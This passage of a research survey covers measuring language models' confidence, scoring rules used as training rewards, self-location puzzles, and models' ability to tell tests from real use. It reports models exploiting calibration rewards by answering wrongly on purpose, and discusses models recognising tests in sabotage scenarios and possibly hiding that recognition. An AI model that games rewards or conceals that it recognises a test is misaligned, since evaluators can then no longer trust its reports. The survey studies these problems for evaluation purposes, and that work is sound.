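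The third claim concerns three methods: asking a model for its confidence, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading off the probability it gives to a word such as "True". Models choose their words partly at random, so a single stated number depends partly on chance. Counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which determines how strongly the model favours likely words. Keeling and Street would use the settings that draw words with exactly the probabilities learned in training, but they still see no established reason why the counts should match a credence. The third method gives probabilities for words rather than for propositions, which are what credences are about.

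Reinforcement learning creates another difficulty for counting. In this kind of training, a program rewards a model's answers, and highly rewarded answers become more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that the model can end up putting most of its probability on a single output. It might then give the same answer 99 times out of 100 without being 99% confident in it.

### One number behind many answers

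*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) bears on the second claim. Researchers at Google DeepMind strengthened or weakened confidence signals inside models that could either answer a question or decline to. The models declined less often when the signals were stronger and more often when they were weaker, which is some evidence of an internal state with the causal role that Keeling and Street have in mind. The models' stated confidence also helped to predict when they would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the output probabilities.

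Smolin and Wilder ask a less demanding question: whether a single number can predict what a model will say and choose. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, three about a probability and 13 about decisions. They then inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

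For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The best models' answers to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

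Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that models have beliefs. An evaluator often doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a number that predicts decisions is useful whether or not it counts as a belief. But all three areas concern ordinary facts about patients, players and experiments, so the results don't show that a single number also underlies a model's answers about which session it is in.

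### Calibration on ordinary questions

The probabilities a model states can predict its decisions and still be very inaccurate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every problem.

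The model's stated probabilities were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how often it would solve them. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence may come from selecting problems with high estimates, which also selects for estimates that are too high.

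The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is smaller on easier tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% on a question-answering task and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about physical scenarios, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per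 question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

The unknowable questions are the most similar of these to questions about self-location, because the model has no evidence to favour one option over another. Models mostly stated 25%, as equal credences would give, but they were right more often than that, so they were underconfident.

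Developers rarely publish such figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reports contain results on dozens of benchmarks, but no report gives a measure of calibration.

### Confidence and action

A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, and coherent if they match how the model acts. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that they can have one property without the other.

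In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and repeated this 512 times. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Every model stayed overconfident, with an average stated chance above 50% even after it had seen itself fail half the time. Yet the models' decisions were roughly those of an agent that believed these numbers and maximised its expected utility.

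This test is fairly easy to pass, for two reasons. First, Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's utility function from its own decisions, so a mismatch between those decisions and the model's stated confidence can be explained as caution. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. They interpreted this as strong risk aversion. Second, the model stated its confidence and made its decision in the same session, so it could have matched one to the other.

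*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions and without assuming particular utilities for the model. In each task, a model was given some facts about a patient and could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about whether the patient has the condition, someone who has seen that probability should learn nothing more about this from the model's decision.

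All 16 combinations of a model and a medical task failed this test, so the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out. The amount was often small. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the condition reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second test was whether the models' choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

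*Confident at the moment of action* describes other research that found larger gaps. When models bet on prediction markets, decided whether to use a tool, or replied to users who challenged them, their actions often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately.

Some of these contradictions may come from the wording. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above a third, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that won two points or lost one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra followed all three descriptions closely. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly found that when models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, newer models' judgements are more consistent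 with their stated confidence.

Yamin and colleagues also told models that they would be scored by squared error (the Brier score). For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the stated probabilities changed no more than when the same question was repeated. A single forecaster has no reason to change an honest report under this rule, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore how they are scored. A better test would use scoring rules that favour different reports, as total and average scoring do for copies.

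### Scoring rules as training rewards

A scoring rule in a prompt is only a description of a payment, but developers can also use the rule to train the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a guess costs nothing, and the model has no reason to admit that it is guessing. They have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract the Brier score:

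reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The best confidence to state is p, as in the single-forecaster proof, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer that is most likely to be right.

Without the first term, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model could then get a perfect score on every question by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

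Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with several paragraphs, but the researchers sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested the model on these questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

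| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, it halved the error, to 21 percentage points. Training on mathematics had a similar result, with an error of 10 percentage points on mathematics and 25 on other subjects. Outside its training area, the model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, and these confidences sometimes added up to more than 100%.

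Changing the training reward reduced the model's error more than changing its instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards of this kind make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. Besides being proper, a safe reward must never be lower for a right answer than for a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. The reward above just meets this condition, since at zero confidence it is 0 in both cases. If the Brier score counts double, a right answer with zero confidence gets 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one gets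 0. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model then does better to answer wrongly on purpose and state zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

Models in training found these loopholes. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with several rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are its accuracies on their version of HotpotQA:

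| Training reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The loophole didn't always have this effect. Doubling the Brier score barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost nothing on another. Among the safe rewards, those that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models, although in theory they all reward the same honest report.

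A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score, and also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

### When one event produces several training episodes

An episode is one attempt by a model during training, and it receives one reward. In the experiments above, the trainer chose how many episodes each question would have, so the number didn't depend on the answer. When the number does depend on the answer, how the trainer combines the rewards affects what the model learns to report.

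Suppose a wheel has a 60% chance of landing on green and a 40% chance of landing on amber. Green leads to one episode and amber to six. In every episode, the model sees the same text and reports a probability of green, and its reward is minus the Brier score. After each episode, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded reports more likely. Let g(w) be the average adjustment from one episode when the wheel lands on w. In the simplest methods, g(w) points in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest when the wheel lands on w.

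If the program adds up the adjustments from all n(w) episodes, the average adjustment per spin is

Σ p(w) n(w) g(w).

That is the direction in which the expected *total* reward rises fastest, so the scoring weights are the numbers of episodes. The report that training favours is

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6) = 20%.

If the program instead divides each spin's sum by n(w), the average adjustment is Σ p(w) g(w). Each spin then counts once, as in average scoring, and training favours a report of 60%.

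Only an average over the episodes *from one spin* has this effect. Training programs usually average over a large batch, which may contain episodes from hundreds of spins. The favoured report then stays close to the one under total scoring, here 20%, as it does when an evaluator pools many rounds of Sleeping Beauty. A developer who trains on every logged session and averages over large batches is therefore using total scoring, perhaps unintentionally.

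Damani and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. This common shortcut would distort the result further if each group consisted of all the episodes from one spin. A green spin would produce a group of one, whose reward always equals the average. The model would therefore learn nothing from green spins, and training would push its reported probability of green towards zero. The trainer can avoid this by sampling the same number of answers, at least two, for every episode and comparing rewards only within each episode.

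By contrast, crediting each episode with the summed rewards of all the episodes from its spin makes no difference on average. As long as the model samples its reports independently, the other episodes' rewards only add noise, so training still favours 20%, not the 4% that an evidential thirder would report to get a low total penalty.

Training of this kind moves a model towards the report that is best when chosen in advance, whatever credence or decision theory the model started with. So if a trained model reports 20%, the evaluator can't tell whether it has become a thirder or has only learned which number earns the most reward.

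### What models say about Sleeping Beauty

Apart from a public poll of models, there seem to be no studies of how language models answer the Sleeping Beauty problem or similar problems about duplicates. As described earlier, Hao and Ho asked models whether an identical deployment was "them", but did not ask for a probability.

A useful test needs unfamiliar wording and numbers for which neither 1/2 nor 1/3 is the answer. Philosophers have argued in print about the original Sleeping Beauty puzzle for more than 25 years, so a model that answers 1/3 may be repeating the answer it has seen most often. Polling more models on that puzzle would not help much. Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the arguments are in print too.

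### An experiment with one session or six

In one suitable test, a courier company that has lost a parcel spins a wheel with a 60% chance of landing on green. The company sends a model one query if the wheel lands on green, or six identical queries, each in a new session, if it lands on amber. Each query includes a description of this setup and the question of how likely it is that the wheel landed on green. The new sessions take the place of the memory loss in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The experimenter should actually spin the wheel and send the queries this way, so that the description is true.

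A thirder's credence in green is 20% and a halfer's is 60%. The experimenter then varies what the text says about the Brier penalty:

- **Own score.** Only the penalty from this session matters.
- **Total.** The total penalty over all the sessions that the spin produced should be low.
- **Average.** The average penalty over those sessions should be low.

The reasoning about Beauty's reports gives a different pattern for each combination of credence and decision theory.

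| Reporter | Own score | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Causal halfer | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Evidential thirder | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Evidential halfer | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Thirder who ignores the payment | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Halfer who ignores the payment | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model that follows Armstrong's theory and picks the best report in advance would say 20% under the total rule and 60% under the average rule. It would look like a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, depending on how it interprets the instruction to care only about its own score. Conitzer's case with white, black and grey rooms would distinguish it from an evidential halfer, who overstates the probability of "opposite" in that case under the total rule. But a causal thirder could still give the same answers as this model throughout.

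Several checks would rule out duller explanations:

1. In one version the company always sends a single query. The answer should be 60%, and a shift towards 50% would reveal a general bias.
2. In another, an auditor picks one query at random from the records of thousands of spins, and the model states the probability that it followed a green spin. The answer is 20%. A model that gets this wrong may have trouble with the arithmetic.
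3. Before the spin, a separate session chooses the number that every later session will report. It should choose 20% for the total and 60% for the average, even if the later sessions would answer differently.
4. The number of queries after amber varies. A thirder's credence in green is 43% with two queries, 20% with six and 7% with twenty, while a halfer's is always 60%. A memorised answer would not follow either pattern.

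The experimenter should also vary the story, replacing the courier with hospitals, libraries or weather stations and sometimes having the more likely colour produce more queries. Each version needs many sessions. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. The experimenter should therefore look at all the answers, not just the average. If the answer is 20% in half the sessions and 60% in the other half, the average is 40%, which is not any reporter's answer in the table.

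If a model gives the same number under every payment rule, it may be reporting its credence regardless of the payment, or it may disregard the payment because it is imaginary. Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A second experiment could use real rewards to train two copies of an open-weight model on wheel problems, one with summed rewards and one with rewards averaged within each spin. Both copies would then answer questions about new stories that don't mention a payment. If the training carries over, the first should answer like a thirder and the second like a halfer. If both return to the answer they gave before training, they have learned only how to respond to stories about wheels. The results of Damani and colleagues suggest that the training would carry over only partly, since their own training improved calibration much less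 on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

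## Measuring whether models can tell tests from real use

Whether a session is a test or real use is a self-locating question with a known answer. Engineers know which sessions they set up as tests, and a provider's logs show which came from customers. If a model states how likely it is that a session is a test, evaluators can compare its answer with the truth. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference evaluation awareness. They worry about it because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, or deployment.

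One early measurement, the "stages" task in the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, asks models to classify short excerpts of text as coming from a test or from deployment (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026). In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 whole transcripts from 61 sources. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, meaning models that work through a task with tools.

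### EvalDetectBench

EvalDetectBench is an updated version of Needham's method, with 746 transcripts.

| | Chats | Agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 315 | 98 | 413 |
| Real use | 188 | 145 | 333 |

The tests come from 29 benchmarks, including many that developers report when they release a model. They range from graduate-level science questions and software bugs to staged scenarios that give a model a chance to scheme. Most of the real transcripts are coding sessions and chats that users made public, so they may differ from any one provider's traffic.

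The researchers show a transcript to a model, which they call the judge, and ask it one of 20 questions, each with two possible answers. Seventeen are direct, such as whether the output is more likely to go to a user or to somebody who will score it. The other three avoid mentioning evaluation. One asks whether a subtly incorrect answer would be likely to cause anyone concrete harm.

How well a question works depends on the judge. A question about who benefits from the interaction was among the best for five of the six models compared, but GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on it. Li and colleagues therefore choose questions separately for each judge. They try all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and keep the one with the highest AUROC. This raises AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with Needham's fixed set of five questions. The published results appear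 to include the transcripts used for choosing the questions, so they may be slightly inflated, but the method also did well on held-out transcripts in a check with four models.

| Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 |
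| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

All 12 judges did much better than chance. The newest model from each of the three companies beat that company's older models, and the newest judges date from early 2026, so current models can probably do even better.

Part of a transcript's score depends on which model wrote it. Li and colleagues had six models each judge about 50 transcripts from each of the same six models. All the transcripts came from real use, but the writer's identity still explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like, apparently because of their style. When the researchers kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply, the tasks that people had given to Opus looked the most test-like.

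A judge could get a good or bad score by reacting to the style of the model that wrote a transcript. If most of the real transcripts came from Opus, for example, the judges would find them easier to tell from tests. The simplest remedy is to use real transcripts from the judge's own family of models. Where these are unavailable, Li and colleagues slightly adjust the scores of the real transcripts to reduce the differences between writers. This raises AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six judges they checked. The table shows the figures before this adjustment.

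### A share of votes is not a credence

Li and colleagues score each transcript by the share of the chosen questions that the judge answered with "evaluation". They call this score P(eval), but it need not equal the judge's credence that the transcript is a test. With five questions, the score can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. A judge with a credence of 60% might give the more likely answer, "evaluation", to every question, which would produce a score of 100%.

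The questions also concern different propositions, so an average of the answers isn't a credence in any one of them. On software and office tasks from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to measure performance, but usually said that the interaction came from a benchmark. One office task included a warning that somebody would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test, whereas GPT-5.4 noted that real work gets reviewed too.

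The scores would be badly calibrated if read as probabilities. In the experiment with six writers, six judges and two fixed questions, the average score was about 50%, though every transcript was real. This is part of why Li and colleagues rely mainly on AUROC. A question that mentions evaluation may make every judge more likely to answer "evaluation", but if it raises all the scores equally, their ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

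AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the judge ranks the sessions. A judge that gives every test a 2% probability of being a test and every real session 1% has an AUROC of 1, and so does a judge that gives them 99% and 98%.

Other numbers in this field also measure something other than the model's own credence. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 reads another model's answer and scores from 0 to 100 how strongly it shows awareness of a test. Aranguri, in *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, uses the probabilities of a model's possible next words to estimate how likely the model is to mention being tested. That likelihood could be low even if the model were certain it was in a test.

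In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking for a credence. In one prompt, they tell a model to give the probability that a partial transcript comes from real use, to at least seven decimal places, and to avoid habitual answers such as 0.5 and 0.9. They used these numbers to choose the most realistic next step in a simulated test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the simulated test more realistic than a real transcript in 37% of comparisons, up from 12%. But choosing the best step requires only a good ranking, so the improvement doesn't show that nine in ten of the transcripts rated at 0.9 come from real use. The prompt also leaves out how common tests are among the transcripts, and the right probability depends on that.

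### How common the tests are

Tests make up 55% of the transcripts in EvalDetectBench. Suppose a judge that is calibrated on this mix gives a transcript a 90% probability of being a test. If only 1% of a provider's sessions are tests, the same evidence should lead to a much lower number:

1. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1.
2. Before the judge reads a transcript, the odds that it is a test are 413 to 333, or 1.24 to 1.
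3. The evidence in the transcript has therefore multiplied the odds by 9/1.24, or about 7.3.
4. If 1% of sessions are tests, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 7.3 gives about 0.073 to 1, or a probability of about 7%.

| Calibrated probability if 55% are tests | If 10% are tests | If 1% are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 45% | 7% |
| 99% | 90% | 45% |

The calculation assumes that the provider's tests and real sessions resemble those in EvalDetectBench. If the provider's tests are more realistic than the benchmark's, even 7% is too high.

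When tests are rare, even a judge with a high AUROC can be wrong about most of the sessions it labels as tests. Suppose a judge labels 80% of tests and 20% of real sessions as tests, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.88. Among 100,000 sessions of which 1,000 are tests, it will label 800 tests and 19,800 real sessions as tests, so only about 4% of the sessions it labels as tests are tests.

A model that knows tests are much rarer than real use should rarely be confident that it is in a test, even if it is good at spotting them. A model that has seen many tests and few real sessions in training might greatly overestimate how common tests are. An evaluator who sees only that the model's probability is wrong can't tell whether the model misread the transcript or started with a wrong estimate of how common tests are. A copy that doesn't know how many runs share its text must also decide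 how to weight the possibilities.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, and a standard formula separates them. Group the transcripts by the probability that the judge gave them. Let pₖ be the probability for group k, fₖ the group's share of all the transcripts, and oₖ the proportion of the group that are tests. Let o be the proportion of tests overall. The average penalty in group k is

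oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ),

by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. The average of oₖ over all the transcripts is o, so the average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) is o(1 − o) minus the average of (oₖ − o)². The whole score is therefore

Brier = o(1 − o) + Σ fₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ fₖ(oₖ − o)².

The first term is the score a judge would get by giving every transcript the same probability of being a test, equal to the overall proportion of tests. The second is the calibration error, which is zero if the proportion of tests in each group matches the probability the judge stated for it. The third is discrimination, which measures how well the judge separates tests from real sessions and lowers the score.

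The sharper of the two calibrated reviewers described earlier put the probability of a test at 90% for nine tenths of the tests and one tenth of the real sessions, and at 10% for the rest. Half of those transcripts were tests. The table shows what happens if a judge keeps answering this way when only 1% of transcripts are tests.

| | Half are tests | 1% are tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for always stating the overall proportion | 0.2500 | 0.0099 |
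| Plus calibration error | 0.0000 | 0.0808 |
| Minus discrimination | 0.1600 | 0.0007 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Brier score and AUROC stay the same, but a judge that was good now does much worse than one that reads nothing. When 1% are tests, always saying 1% gives a Brier score about nine times lower, and lower is better. Even if the judge corrected its two answers to 8.3% and 0.1%, its score would be 0.0092, only slightly better than the 0.0099 for always saying 1%. A small Brier score on rare events is therefore little evidence by itself that a judge can tell tests from real use.

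The same split explains the results of Khaitan and colleagues, who had a model estimate its chance of resolving open conjectures. Always stating the overall success rate would score 0.093. Grouping the 87 problems into their five bands of stated probability adds 0.267 for calibration error and subtracts 0.010 for discrimination. The total of 0.350 is very close to the published score, and calibration error accounts for all of the excess over 0.093.

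Calibration is the easier part to repair. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, found that a model ranked cases well but gave an average probability of 22% to something that was true about 6% of the time. Fitting a curve that converted stated probabilities into observed frequencies reduced the calibration error from 0.17 to under 0.02, and no converted probability was above 45%. A similar curve could correct a model's estimates of whether it is being tested, but only for sessions with the same proportion of tests as the data used to fit the curve.

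### What models mention without being asked

Another way to measure evaluation awareness is to check whether models bring it up unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They built the simulation on Petri, an auditing tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. The percentages below show how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test.

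| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These figures include passing and hypothetical remarks, and models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning. The model playing the user can also rewind the conversation if the other model grows suspicious, so the final version contains fewer mentions of a test than the average version.

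Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often models mention tests in real sessions. If a model mentions them equally often in tests and in real use, a remark about testing is no evidence of a test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam, an open-weight model. Another model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, both in Reflection's safety tests and in responses to prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Beam mentioned tests about as often in both, except when the tests contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Reflection expected this exception because Beam sometimes points out that the user is attempting a jailbreak.

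The WildChat prompts are from real people, but they aren't Beam's own traffic, and people may ask a new open-weight model for different things. Reflection also cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### Why the same models can do well or badly

Souly and colleagues also showed the models a real session and a simulated one side by side and asked them which was the test. They took the real sessions from the institute's own records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had their simulation recreate the tasks from summaries. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 62% of the time, and most models did slightly worse than chance. But the models could easily tell the *sabotage* scenarios from real sessions, often because the stakes were so high.

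Souly and colleagues conclude that their simulated environment was realistic but that the tasks revealed that the sessions were tests. They think this may be unavoidable, since many dangerous situations seldom arise in today's deployments. However, all the real sessions involved Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated sessions that it had produced itself. For every judge except Sonnet 4.5, the real and simulated sessions therefore had different writers, and EvalDetectBench has shown that this can affect the answers.

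Newer models rarely mistake standard Petri tests for real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the test in 2% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The figures rose to 7% and 6% after the researchers had the models themselves suggest improvements at each step of the test. In Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger's *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8%.

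If a model compared transcripts by giving each one a single score, choosing the test in 2% of pairs would correspond to an AUROC of 0.98. But the choices don't always fit this assumption. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two simulated versions of the same task with each other and with the real session. In 13 of 250 cases, the version that looked more realistic in the direct comparison did worse against the real session, which couldn't happen if the model gave each transcript one fixed probability. These cases are rare enough that some may be due to chance, since each comparison involved only two judgements.

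An AUROC or a win rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of transcripts, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 does not measure its general ability to recognise tests.

### Someone else's transcript and one's own session

In EvalDetectBench, a model reads a conversation and judges whether "the above conversation" was a test. The model's own session is part of a research project either way, so the correct answer to "Are you in a test now?" would always be yes. The benchmark therefore measures knowledge about a document. A model could do this very well without ever applying it to its own situation.

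A judge also has different evidence from a model in the middle of a session. The judge can read the finished transcript, including any clumsily invented details in the last few messages, while the model has only what has happened so far. A judge who is shown two transcripts and told that exactly one is a test also knows that the odds are even, information that a model at work doesn't get.

One of Souly and colleagues' methods comes closer to the model's own position. They loaded a transcript as if it were the model's own past conversation, then asked the model whether that conversation had been a test. But the question is itself a clue, since customers rarely ask it. If evaluators ask it only in tests, a model that has noticed this should give a 100% probability of being in a test.

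To avoid this problem, evaluators could copy a real session at some point and ask the copy instead. The copy is then in a test, so the question must be whether the conversation before the copying came from a user or an engineer. Evaluators could ask the same question in copies of their tests, so that the model couldn't infer the answer from being asked.

The wording must also separate two easily confused beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between thinking that a question looks like a benchmark item and thinking that somebody is testing the model. A student who pastes in an exam question gives the model good reason for the first belief, even though the session is real use. An engineer can also hide a test in an ordinary request to reformat a spreadsheet.

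A model's unprompted remarks about being tested concern its own session, but they show only that it considered the possibility. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the rate of such remarks as a lower limit on awareness, and the success rate when models are asked as probably closer to an upper limit. A self-locating credence could lie anywhere between the two.

### What a calibration study would need

To measure calibration, evaluators would ask a model for the probability that it is being tested, in many sessions whose origin they know, and then check how often the sessions given each probability were tests. Several details could make the result unreliable.

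- **The share of tests.** The evaluators should tell the model the share, or accept that they are partly testing its guess. They can still use more tests than real traffic contains if they weight the results. With 1,000 tests and a random 1,000 of 99,000 real sessions, each real session should count 99 times.
- **Matching.** The same model should have written the test and real transcripts, and similar tasks should appear in both. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), researchers compared their tests with 30 real sessions and made sure that 10 of these contained misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour wouldn't give a test away.
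- **Refusals.** ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that dropping refusals flatters models that refuse the hard questions. In their own benchmark, they replace a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. In a study of tests and real use, a refusal could count as the overall share of tests.
- **Fine enough answers.** *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police reports on road accidents, includes a proof that coarse answers can make calibration impossible for rare events. If 1% of sessions are tests and the lowest answer above zero is 20%, as with five votes, a calibrated model must answer exactly zero for at least 95% of sessions. Under the logarithmic score, a single test among those sessions would bring an infinite penalty.
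- **Enough sessions.** Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 unrelated sessions a probability of 1%. About 10 will be tests, but by chance the number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16. With 100,000 sessions, the observed share would probably lie between 0.94% and 1.06%.

Needham's transcripts and EvalDetectBench supply labelled conversations, so a first study could replace their binary questions with a request for a probability. It would be harder to get real sessions from the model's provider, with users' permission and in the proportions in which they occur.

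Even a study with all these data would have to assume that the model gives its real opinion. Li and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. If 1% of sessions were tests, a model that recognised them but always gave a 1% probability of being tested would be perfectly calibrated. It would also appear unable to tell tests from real use, because its answer would be the same for both.

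## Testing whether a stated belief is honest

A model's stated probability can mislead for three reasons. The model may honestly report a mistaken belief. It may believe one thing and report another, as when a model recognises that it is being tested but hides this. Or it may have no stable belief on the question, so its answer depends on the wording or on chance.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 sessions are tests, and that three models each give a 10% probability of a test in every session.

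| What lies behind the 10% | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the model can't spot tests and thinks they are rare | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Dishonesty: the model recognises every test but doesn't say so | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| No belief: the model also gives 10% when asked if the session is real | 0.49 | 0.5 |

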